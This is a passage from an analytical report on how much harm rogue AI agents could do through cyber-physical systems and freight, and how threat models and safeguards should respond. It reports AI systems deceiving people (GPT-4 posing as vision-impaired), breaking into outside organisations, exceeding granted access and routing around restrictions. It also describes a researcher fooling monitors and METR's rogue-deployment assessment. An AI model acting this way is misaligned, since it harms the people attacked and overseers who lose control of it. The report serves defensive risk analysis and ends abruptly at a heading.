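The following month, a newer version of the same model completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that no model had done so before. With ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The fact that the model succeeded at all is more informative than the exact rate, especially since the previous version never did. AISI capped how much text the model could process on each attempt, and expects a higher cap would improve the results.

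The simulated plant was an easier target than a real one because it had no staff defending it and no defensive software, and the model faced no consequences for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell how the models would perform against well-defended systems. In Poland, defensive software and alert operators limited the damage at the two heat plants.

Models have since become much better at getting through office networks. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a harder exercise called Zero Energy, which simulates a company's office network and contains no industrial plant. AISI had the network's design reviewed for security and did not deliberately leave a way through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards switched off (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*,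 2026). Since the office network was where Mythos Preview got stuck in April, today's best models would probably succeed on Cooling Tower more than three times in ten.

Some evidence also comes from tests on physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. OT, or operational technology, is the industry's term for the computers and devices that run physical processes. The models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when something blocked them, and moved equipment they had not seen before.

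These tests are strong evidence that AI models can operate industrial machinery. But causing lasting damage at a working plant would be much harder than moving equipment in a laboratory, because the agent would also have to deal with safety equipment and a crew who know how the plant normally runs.

### What happened at a Mexican water utility

An AI model has already tried to reach a real control system during an attack. In February 2026, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from someone who had broken into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to study the attack on the utility.

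Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of the files, most of them AI-written malicious programs. The unidentified intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to gather intelligence about it. The intruder had previously shown no interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it.

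During this search, Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial side. It correctly worked out what the server was for and rated it as an important target. It then researched the system and made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the control systems.

The attack therefore ended one step short of the control systems, and no water customer is known to have noticed anything. The barrier that held was a login, which works only until someone obtains or guesses the right credential. The float switch in the waterworks example offers much stronger protection because it still works after an attacker has gained full control of the software.

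A person chose the victim and ordered the search, so Claude was not a rogue agent in this case. But Claude picked out the server because it seemed valuable, without being told to look for industrial equipment, and a rogue agent with a broad task might do the same. One of the models in Anthropic's tests scanned about 9,000 possible targets when it couldn't find the one it had been given. An agent searching on that scale could easily come across a control system that nobody had mentioned.

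A rogue agent might also disrupt the system unintentionally. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in July 2026 through the volume of their activity. A similar crash in an old controller might stop a pump, which would be more serious than the inconvenience of losing an office system.

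### How much expertise an attacker still needs

Attacks on industrial systems used to require people who understood both computer networks and industrial engineering. Some security specialists warn that AI is removing this obstacle. Sabin describes tests by the security company Frenos, which gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to plan how to reach a particular objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 required a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts.

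The other results are harder to interpret. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scorers lacked the ability or refused to help. Nobody carried out the plans, either. The open-weight result still matters for rogue agents, because an agent that escaped its developer's control would most likely have to run on an open-weight model.

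Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, argues that AI can also study a network for longer than a human intruder can, because it doesn't need to eat or sleep. He thinks a better control program around the models would have raised their scores. Frenos and Booz Allen both have a commercial interest in alarming people who run power stations, but the results from AISI, which has nothing to sell, lend some support to their claims.

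Dragos is more cautious. It agrees that attackers now need less industrial knowledge, since Claude took only hours to supply the knowledge that the Mexican intruder lacked. But it says that current models have not given attackers any new ability specific to industrial systems. It also says that it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in a real attack, and that some public discussion has amplified fear and hype. This is consistent with Booz Allen's results, which come from tests of what models could do rather than from real attacks.

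One reason to be cautious in estimating a rogue agent's leverage is that an attacker who has broken into the network still faces obstacles. For example, the attacker needs to know how the particular site is set up. Two waterworks may use identical controllers but connect them to different pumps, so a command that empties a tank at one might do nothing at the other. AI models have plenty of general engineering knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't reveal which pump each controller runs.

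The need to learn how a particular plant works is a real obstacle for a rogue agent, but it is probably shrinking. Utilities have to document their plants so that engineers can maintain them, and AI models read technical documents very quickly. Official guidance already advises utilities to protect network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of plant operations, because they stay useful to attackers for years.

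Isolation is another obstacle, because software can't send commands to a plant with no connection to any outside network. But complete isolation is rare, and how well partial isolation works depends on how the connection is configured. The Zero Energy and Booz Allen results suggest that barriers between networks will delay a capable agent less than they delay a person. Dragos, despite its caution, expects defenses that only try to keep intruders out to become less effective as models improve, and wants utilities to watch their industrial networks for intruders as well.

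Manual operation is the obstacle to a takeover that AI progress weakens least. An engineer can restore power by closing a breaker by hand, however clever the attacker was. Tim Conway, who teaches industrial security at the training company SANS, argues that the main task in a defence exercise is to learn "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". Most participants in that exercise are military cyber specialists who don't normally run power stations, so they have to learn, for example, what it means for an operator to be unable to monitor a generator.

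However, manual operation requires enough people. In Ukraine, crews could reach the affected substations within a few hours. If an attack hit many more sites at once, some customers would wait much longer. Sabin reports that many operators of water systems and similar services are already short of staff and money. Some processes also change too quickly for anyone to control by hand.

Simple physical sabotage is also effective. In 2022, an attack on two electricity substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers, some for about four days. That is up to 4.3 million customer-hours, compared with at most 1.35 million in the much more elaborate attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015. The North Carolina attack affected a fifth as many customers, but the outage lasted longer because damaged equipment took days to repair or replace.

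The saboteurs who attacked two German substations in 2026 did less harm to customers. Machine reports that the wider electricity supply stayed stable despite the sudden loss of generating units. Large grids keep spare capacity for such losses, so shutting down power stations doesn't necessarily cause a blackout.

This is a strong argument against a utility concentrating its limited security budget on AI and neglecting fences and spare transformers. It is less relevant to rogue agents, which, unlike human saboteurs, can't attack physically unless they persuade or pay someone to help. Spare parts and reserve power are worth having because they shorten the recovery whatever caused the damage.

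### Official guidance on AI in industrial systems

An agent doesn't have to break into a control system if its owner has connected it to one. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice on connecting AI to these systems safely. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that humans are ultimately responsible for the physical safety of people and property. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

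The agencies distinguish predictive models from language models and the agents built on them. Predictive models learn patterns from data such as temperature readings and are typically used near the machines, for example to spot a bearing that is wearing out. Language models and agents typically work in the office, perhaps on data exported from the plant. An agent used this way has no control point to misuse. It could still mislead an engineer with a bad recommendation, but the engineer would have a chance to reject it.

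CISA recommends preserving this separation by having the plant send its data out to the AI system, so that the AI never needs a permanent connection into the plant. The agencies give the example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance, which needs years of sensor readings and maintenance records but not the ability to switch the generator off. This recommendation is the most useful in the document because it would protect the plant even if the AI behaved very badly.

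If an operator does let AI control equipment, the agencies want a person involved in important decisions. They recognise that this may not be enough, since a problem can escalate before the operator notices it. They therefore recommend setting limits for safe behaviour and having a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI performs below an acceptable level. This fallback works best if it runs on equipment the AI can't change.

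An owner may also acquire AI without planning to. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it. A utility that has kept agents out of its control room might therefore install one inside a replacement part. CISA advises buyers to make suppliers disclose AI features, to ask whether the product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to insist on being able to turn the AI off.

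The guidance recommends recording an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then tell after an incident whether the AI or an operator had opened a valve. Broader official advice on agents recommends similar records, but they are especially useful in a plant because the same command may be routine at one time and dangerous at another.

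All of this advice is voluntary, and some will be hard to follow. A small utility may not have anyone who can question a supplier closely about AI, or a test plant where it can try a new system before connecting it to real pumps.

The agencies also warn that relying on AI could cause staff to lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. This may be the most serious long-term risk, because manual operation is how staff restored power in Ukraine in 2015. A utility might install AI to save labour and, after years of it working well, have few people left who can operate the plant by hand. The danger would be hard to see until the system failed. CISA recommends that staff keep up their manual skills and practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and what they can see, hear and feel.

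## Freight and logistics systems

Shipping companies can also fall back on people when their computers fail. In June 2017, malware wrecked the computers of Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company, and staff still moved about 80% of its usual cargo. An agent that took over a freight company's software could hold up goods for days. Stealing them would be much harder, because someone has to drive the truck, store the goods and find a buyer.

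### From booking to delivery

Suppose a factory in Ohio hires a broker, a firm that finds trucks for other businesses, to get a truckload of tinned soup to a warehouse in New Jersey. WABC's *8 charged in retail theft ring involving beef, copper and more* (2026) explains that brokers advertise jobs online, trucking companies (carriers) bid for them, and the winner gets the final details of the shipment. Software links most of these steps, but people still handle the goods.

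| Stage | What software typically does | What people typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Quotes a price and records the order | Approve unusual prices or very valuable loads |
| Assignment | Advertises the load, collects bids, and looks up the carrier's licence and insurance | Choose a driver |
| Pick-up | Issues a reference number | Check the driver and the paperwork, then load the truck |
| Tracking | Reports the truck's position | Drive, and telephone if something goes wrong |
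| Release | Matches the delivery to the order and starts payment | Unload the goods and sign for them |

A container going overseas involves many more companies. Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18* reports that up to 30 parties communicate up to 200 times about a single container, with much of the work still manual and on paper. At the port, software records where each container sits and signals to the gate which truck may collect it. If that software fails, staff may not know which of several thousand containers a driver has come for.

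An agent could give commands at several points in the freight chain, such as a broker's booking system or a port's gate. Most would take effect slowly enough for a driver or customer to call and ask about them.

### Maersk without its computers

The NotPetya malware reached Maersk through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017) reports that Maersk had to shut down systems in its shipping line, its port operator and its freight forwarder, which arranges shipments for customers, to stop the malware from spreading. The next day Maersk could not take new orders, according to Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017), and cargo was backing up at terminals in the United States, India, Spain and the Netherlands.

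The attack disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals. One was in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where the system that let trucks through the gate stopped working. Longreads' *Russian Malware Is Really Killin It Lately* (2018) describes hundreds of trucks queuing for miles until police told the drivers to turn around.

Maersk's ships sailed normally during the cyberattack, but the affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Maersk's Los Angeles terminal, the port's largest, stayed closed from 27 June to 1 July. Staff then got goods moving again using WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. In Mobile, Alabama, crews loaded and unloaded ships without the computers that normally coordinate the work.

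Maersk rebuilt almost all its IT systems after the NotPetya infection. Jim Hagemann Snabe, its chairman at the time, said the company installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, which would normally take six months. In iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*, he says cargo volume fell by only 20% in that time. FreightWaves' *Maersk* reports a similar figure from the company, a loss of 70,000 standard container units over two weeks. That is about 17% of a normal two weeks' volume, based on about 2.7 million units a quarter.

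Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, or $25 million to $30 million for each of the ten days it was without computers. Knight Capital lost more than $300 million in 45 minutes.

NotPetya delayed containers by destroying Maersk's computers, but it did not give orders to ports or ships or send containers to the wrong place. The attack shows how much Maersk depended on its computers, so it is good evidence of what an agent could do by wiping a shipping company's machines, deliberately or by mistake. It provides almost no evidence of what an agent could do with freight software that was still working. False records might take longer to notice than blank screens, although staff could check them against the identification number painted on every shipping container.

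The 80% figure may also be out of date. Maersk managed so well partly because much of its business still ran on paper. Snabe warned that human resilience would no longer be enough once all the documents were digital and the ships sailed themselves. Utilities face the same problem if AI leaves them with few people who can run a plant by hand.

### DP World shuts itself down

A port can also stop because its operator is responding to an intrusion. On Friday 10 November 2023, the port operator DP World found an intruder in the network of its Australian business. It disconnected the network from the internet, which also cut the communications it needed for trucks to collect and deliver containers at its ports. DP World's *Cybersecurity incident* says that its Brisbane, Fremantle, Melbourne and Sydney terminals resumed full operations at 9 a.m. on Monday.

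The closure lasted less than three days, but DP World handles about 40% of Australia's freight trade, according to DW's *DP World ports in Australia reopen after cyber attack* (2023). Jose's *DP World Says Hackers Stole Australian Ports Employee Data* reports that the company took until 20 November to clear a backlog of more than 30,000 containers. The time *T* in the loss calculation was therefore about ten days, most of it after the ports had reopened.

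The intruder stole some employees' personal information. DP World found no ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays), and its own decision to disconnect caused the delay. An agent could cause a similar delay without controlling any cranes or gates, by getting into the company's network and alarming the staff who discover it into disconnecting.

Disconnecting was probably still the right decision. DP World couldn't know what the intruder would do next, and Maersk's experience had shown how much worse the disruption can get if malware spreads. But quick containment, which CISA now urges for intrusions by AI agents, is much less disruptive when a company can isolate its office computers without losing contact with the truckers at its gates.

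### Stolen freight

Thieves have gone further than NotPetya did by using software to divert cargo to themselves. They pose online as a legitimate carrier, win a job and collect the load.

Thefts of this kind are becoming more valuable, though not clearly more common. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) counts 2,646 confirmed cargo thefts in the United States and Canada in 2025, up 18% from 2024. Estimated losses rose 60% because thieves chose more valuable loads. These figures cover all cargo theft, including break-ins at truck stops. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) gives the same totals in a warning about online impersonation, which could lead readers to think impersonation caused the whole loss.

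In the first nine months of 2026, cargo thefts fell 25% from a year earlier to 2,072, while estimated losses rose 39% to $718.9 million, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). It also reports that "fictitious pickups", in which criminals obtain a shipment by deception, rose from 18% to roughly 25% of incidents in the third quarter. If the 18% refers to the same quarter of 2025, the number of fictitious pickups changed little, from about 147 of about 816 incidents to about 137 of 547, and their share rose because other thefts fell.

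The dollar figures are imprecise. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) puts losses for the first three months of 2026 at $131.58 million, yet in June Verisk put losses for the first five months at just over $121 million. The two figures may count different things. The shift towards expensive loads is probably real, since thefts with a documented value of at least $1 million rose from 9 to 19 between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

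According to American prosecutors, such thefts take many people. In June 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Eight Charged In International Cargo Theft Conspiracy*, alleged that a group had stolen at least $10 million of goods since March 2023, from eggs to cryptocurrency mining machines. The group allegedly relied on a dispatcher abroad, drivers and workers in the United States, and buyers who resold the goods. Over about 40 months, $10 million averages $250,000 a month, slightly less than the average value of one cargo theft in 2025. WABC describes a separate case in which the defendants allegedly got shipping information from hackers, then leased trucks and went to warehouses.

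An AI agent might be able to replace the hackers, and perhaps the dispatcher, because they work by message and telephone. It could not replace the people who collected, unloaded and sold the goods. Not all of them need to be criminals, since the FBI describes some of the drivers as "partially unwitting". But an agent that wanted to use the cargo would need someone waiting at the destination who knew what to do with it. Stopping cargo requires only software, and NotPetya did it without anyone at the ports.

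### Agents that quote, book and dispatch

Some freight companies use AI agents for part of this work. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American freight brokers, said in 2025 that its agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including over a million price quotes. Later that year, DHL said its contract logistics business was using agents to schedule appointments and make follow-up calls to drivers.

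These are the companies' own statements, and the number of tasks an agent performs is a poor measure of its authority. A quote commits the broker only if a customer accepts it, and a phone call to a late driver commits the broker to even less. Agents that negotiate have more power. Several start-ups sell voice agents that haggle with carriers by phone, usually within a price range that the broker has set. An agent can go outside that range unless the booking software enforces it.

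A limit on each price would also miss some expensive mistakes. Suppose a broker's agent books 1,000 trucks overnight for loads that don't exist, all at reasonable prices. The broker notices in the morning, before the trucks set off, and pays $200 per truck to cancel, or $200,000 in total. A cap of 100 bookings a night would have limited the loss to $20,000, though the broker would have to raise the cap before a busy holiday.

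People still make some of the most important decisions. Brokers commonly pass unusual cases to an employee, and warehouse staff normally decide whether to hand the goods to the driver. The FBI advises companies to confirm pickups independently before releasing a load, and to keep photographs of drivers, licences and vehicles. Independent confirmation should work well against an impostor if it goes through a channel the impostor doesn't control. It would help less if the broker's own agent made a mistake, because the broker's records would show the booking as genuine, and a warehouse worker who phoned the broker to check would be told so.

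### Agents that get people to help

An agent that needs physical work done could try to hire people. The best-known early example is a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the group now called METR. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, so it hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked, half-joking, whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was operating the web browser for the model, so the test is stronger evidence that the model was willing to deceive than that it could run an errand by itself.

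Real people are sometimes harder to persuade. The agent that invented several identities during AISI's tests in July 2026 also tried to get a stranger's help, but the project's maintainer turned it down.

In a 2025 experiment closer to freight, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers, set prices and chose what to stock. It could also pay staff at Andon Labs, the AI testing company that helped set up the experiment, to restock the shelves. This worked, but Andon Labs had agreed in advance to help, so Claude didn't have to find or persuade anyone. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods for less than they had cost. Claude also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, and employees had to point out that it couldn't.

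## How the cases compare, and what this means for threat models

A server cluster, a bank and a power grid will all carry out a command with a valid credential, but what happens next differs greatly. The table gives one documented case for each kind of system and does not rank them.

| Case | Control point | Effect | Time to detection | Time to recovery | What limited the harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
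| Hugging Face, 2026 (cloud clusters) | Administrator access to server clusters | Agents copied credentials, code and test data | Up to two days at Hugging Face, nine at OpenAI | No full figure, but OpenAI halted training for two weeks | The agents wanted little beyond clues about their test | AI agents |
| ROME, 2025 (computing power) | GPUs on its developers' cloud servers | Cryptocurrency mining | Not published | Not published | The cloud platform's firewall raised alarms | AI agent, possibly through software with a hidden miner |
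| CrowdStrike, 2024 (software updates) | Update channel | About 8.5 million machines crashed | Within 78 minutes | Six days for 97% of machines | CrowdStrike withdrew the file, and customers repaired machines by hand | Faulty software |
| Binance, 2026 (payments) | Service that signed transfers | $6.3 billion left the exchange | During the theft, which lasted almost four hours | Incomplete, with 45% frozen or intercepted after five days | Stablecoin issuers froze coins | People |
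| Knight Capital, 2012 (trading) | Order router | $460 million loss | Almost at once | None, since the loss was final | Trading stopped after 45 minutes | Faulty software |
| Internet Research Agency, 2015–2017 (advertising) | Ordinary advertising accounts | About 10 million Americans saw its ads | Public only in the year after the 2016 election | Hard to define, since nobody can unsee an ad | A small budget and the weak effect of political ads | People |
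| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 (industrial control) | Circuit breakers | About 225,000 customers lost power | At once, when the power went off | Up to six hours for customers, at least two months for the companies | Crews restored power by hand | People |
| Maersk, 2017 (freight) | None, as malware destroyed its computers | Disruption at 17 of 76 terminals | Within a day | Ten days to rebuild its computers | Staff worked without computers | People, using malware that spread by itself |

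People caused four of these cases, faulty software caused two, and AI agents caused two. The agents caused the smallest known losses, but this is only mildly reassuring because ROME's developers never published a cost and the Hugging Face agents had far more access than they used. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to their tests.

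Quick detection often helped less than one might expect, as CrowdStrike and Knight both found. It prevents the most harm when the harm builds up steadily and someone has the authority to stop it. When a single command does all the damage, for example by erasing laptops, faster repair reduces the harm more than quick detection does.

### Disruption and directed control

Stopping a system is usually easier than making it do something specific. A freight network can fail in many ways, but a stolen container reaches a buyer only if the booking, the gate, the truck and the driver all work. A software fault can disrupt a system by accident, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did to airlines, but it is hard to imagine one delivering a truckload of copper to a thief.

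The Binance theft is a counterexample, because the thieves sent billions of dollars where they wanted. Payment, trading and advertising systems are built to carry out precise orders from a distance, so anyone who can give those orders already has directed control. The pattern therefore holds mainly for physical systems, where useful control depends on local facts such as which pump a controller runs. Even in physical systems, attempts at disruption can fail, as when the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating electricity after attackers cut off their remote control.

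The ease of an action is also a poor guide to whether a rogue agent would take it. Disruption seldom helps an agent complete its assigned task, and the agents inside Hugging Face had no use for it. They disrupted OpenAI's package store, but apparently by accident. A threat model that considers only deliberate sabotage would miss this kind of outage.

### Limits, reversibility and aims

The Binance theft also comes close to a controlled comparison. The same thieves took several kinds of coin on the same night, but only the stablecoins had issuers who could freeze them. Reversibility, unlike the attackers' identity, can therefore explain why the outcomes differed between coins.

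Hard limits cap losses whatever the cause. Knight's router had no limit on its total trading, but a customer in India's payment pilot can lose only the sum reserved for a merchant, whether a thief, a software fault or a rogue agent spends it.

Hugging Face fits this pattern poorly, because the agents' aims limited the harm more than any safeguard did. In the loss calculation, min(*r* × *T*, *H*) − *V*, an agent's aims affect the rate of harm, *r*, while a hard limit sets *H*, the most harm possible. Defenders can choose the hard limit but not the next agent's aims, so it makes sense to plan around hard limits even though aims sometimes decide the outcome.

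The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the cap. The thieves at Binance got around the exchange's suspension of withdrawals, and an agent that keeps trying alternatives may well find a similar gap. Before relying on a limit, its owner should find out which credentials can change or bypass it.

### People in the path of money and goods

Large thefts have needed human help, from the casinos in the Bangladesh Bank case to the drivers and buyers in cargo theft. An agent without such help would struggle to carry one out.

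But ROME's mining, if the agent did start it, required no human help. An agent mainly needs people to turn digital value into cash or physical goods, and one seeking more computing power may never have to do that.

Even when an agent needs human help, people may not stop it. The bank branch in Manila paid out stolen money, and the FBI says that some drivers in cargo thefts only partly understand what they are doing. A threat model should therefore assume that needing human help slows an agent and makes discovery more likely, but not that somebody will refuse.

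### Permission as a route

Four of the eight cases involved no break-in, which shows that an organisation can suffer serious harm without an intruder. CrowdStrike and Knight were running their own software with full authority, ROME was using GPUs that its developers had provided, and the Internet Research Agency bought advertisements. The eight cases cover different kinds of system and are not a random sample, so we can't use the proportion to estimate how common each route is.

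Even the Hugging Face intrusion began with granted access. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package store so they could install software. The agents used it to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw.

Industrial control is the main case where a rogue agent may not already have been given access. The attackers in Ukraine had to break in, and a rogue agent would have to as well if plant owners follow official advice to avoid giving AI a permanent connection. But if owners start connecting agents to save labour, a rogue agent could realistically use that access instead.

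Security specialists already consider permissions a priority. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third among the most important work in AI security, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI and better sharing of information about incidents. Several of the authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, including Irregular, which built the tests in which Claude broke into real organisations. RAND, the research institute that reviewed the work, told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias.

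### METR's two threat assessments

In 2024, METR described a threat called rogue replication, in which agents obtain money and computing power, evade shutdown and multiply outside anyone's control. Some of its assumptions now have good support. Cloud companies rent computers to strangers, models can use the rental websites, and a program can hold cryptocurrency without a bank's permission.

The later steps have much less support. No publicly known agent has earned a steady income for itself or kept a population of copies running while people tried to remove them. A large population would not necessarily have much leverage either. Suppliers could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs. A thousand copies on rented servers would still need access to a control point to move a bank's money or stop a pump.

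Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of threat requires self-replication (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). The summer's incidents strengthen the case for giving replication less priority than the misuse of existing access. OpenAI's agents attacked another company while running on OpenAI's own machines, so they never had to copy themselves elsewhere.

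METR has since examined agents in that position. Between 16 February and 16 March, it assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates on its own and that no person has approved or knows about. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

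METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The evidence on means was mixed. Agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, especially when their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's actions.

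METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern well, since most of the agents were trying to understand a scoring system.

A METR researcher assessed opportunity by working inside Anthropic and acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But a model has to do much of its difficult planning in written reasoning, which a company can monitor, and METR judged that the researcher's own notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

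METR published the assessment on 19 May, a week after an agent left the first note on OpenAI's message board. In it, METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

Its conclusion about shutdowns held up fairly well in July. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they had missed one little-used version, which they found and stopped on 29 July. This shows that even the company may not know everything it has running, though nothing here suggests that the agents could resist a company determined to stop them.

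The conclusion also depends on somebody ordering the shutdown. OpenAI began its full response almost ten weeks after the first note appeared. An agent doesn't have to withstand a high-priority effort that the company hasn't started, so a threat model needs to estimate both how long people will take to act and how well the agent can resist.

The July agents don't fit METR's definition neatly either. OpenAI had started their runs, so the agents had permission to operate but not to do what they did. An agent can begin unauthorised work inside an authorised run more easily than it can begin a hidden deployment, because it already has computers and credentials. Gekker and colleagues' experts saw a related gap in threat models for attacks by an AI on the systems that host it, and ranked this fifth among the most cost-effective areas of work.

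METR's pilot had limits as an outside check. Companies could withdraw without any announcement, and could redact or anonymise their private information. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. To protect its working relationships, it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. These limits make the report a poor basis for comparing the companies. They give less reason to doubt its overall conclusion, which was not flattering to any of them. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

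### Apollo's proposal to limit what agents can reach

Apollo Research takes a different approach from assessing what agents can and might do. Stix and her colleagues there argue that researchers don't yet agree on which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control, or how much of each would be dangerous. They therefore recommend limiting three things outside the model:

- **Deployment context** is the agent's job and the place where it does it. Scanning old documents for an army is very different from helping it choose targets.
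- **Affordances** are the resources through which an agent can affect the world, such as internet access or an email account.
- **Permissions** are the actions the agent may take with those resources. An agent might be able to read a social media site but not post on it.

An operator would first decide whether the context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The operator would then give the agent only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and review them regularly. For some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would reject AI whatever the expected benefits.

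The cases support this proposal well. Apollo recommends changes like Replit's decision to separate development databases from live ones, and Robinhood's separate accounts for agents follow the same principle.

Stix and colleagues list critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes environments. Including AI research looks sensible after the summer of 2026, though their main concern was that AI might speed up its own development. Their broader criteria, which include severe consequences and little time to respond, are a better guide than a list of sectors. Operators may have hours to respond to an overfilling water tank, but only seconds to respond to a faulty router at an ordinary trading firm.

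The proposal acknowledges two weaknesses in restricting permissions. One is commercial pressure, because an agent with fewer permissions can do less useful work. The other is that future systems, significantly more advanced than those of 2025, might persuade people to grant more access or get around the restrictions themselves. Within about eight months, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their access by finding unknown flaws in the software that enforced them. Least privilege, the rule that a user should have only the access a task needs, is still worthwhile, but it can't be the only barrier.

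Over the longer term, Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access to cause a serious loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions, they conclude that a loss of control would be very likely sooner or later unless people maintained strong safeguards indefinitely.

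How worrying this is depends on the yearly chance of a triggering failure, which they do not estimate. If that chance is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over a century, that is about 63% if *p* is 1%, and about 1% if *p* is 0.01%. Better safeguards can therefore make a large practical difference even if they never reduce the risk to zero.

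An ordinary malfunction also seems less likely than misalignment to cause a lasting loss of control. CrowdStrike's update and Knight's router both had wide authority and failed badly, but neither acted to stop people from repairing it. A lasting loss of control would probably require either a system that works around attempts to stop it, as the agents did when they replaced their message board, or damage too severe to repair.

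### What the summer of 2026 changed

The summer's incidents changed beliefs about agents' behavior more than beliefs about their capabilities. According to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already implied that leading models could carry out such an attack. Companies' weak responses weren't entirely new either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI laboratory. The institute found that monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current and expected models.

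Since July, though, a sceptic can no longer reasonably call uninstructed attacks on outside organisations hypothetical. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Claude models broke into several real organisations, and AISI's tests produced attempted attacks on real people. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions another case, which came to light in September, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software.

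These events weaken three assumptions that once seemed safe: that an agent must escape its developer's machines before it can harm anyone else, that a long attack needs a person directing each stage, and that a company will act on the warning signs it receives. Nguyen and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and attorneys general in at least four states are investigating the OpenAI incident. Whether a company acts on warning signs depends partly on its management, and the investigations may reveal more about that than another test of the models would.

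The incidents gave much less support to the idea that an agent could take over many kinds of infrastructure at once. In the eight cases, the effects spread beyond the systems that were controlled. CrowdStrike's update disrupted airlines and hospitals, but it gave nobody control of their operations. No publicly known rogue agent has blacked out a town, transferred a large sum of money or diverted a shipment. Estimates of how much harm an agent could do with those systems still rest mainly on attacks by people, faults in ordinary software and laboratory tests.

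### Resilience and its critics

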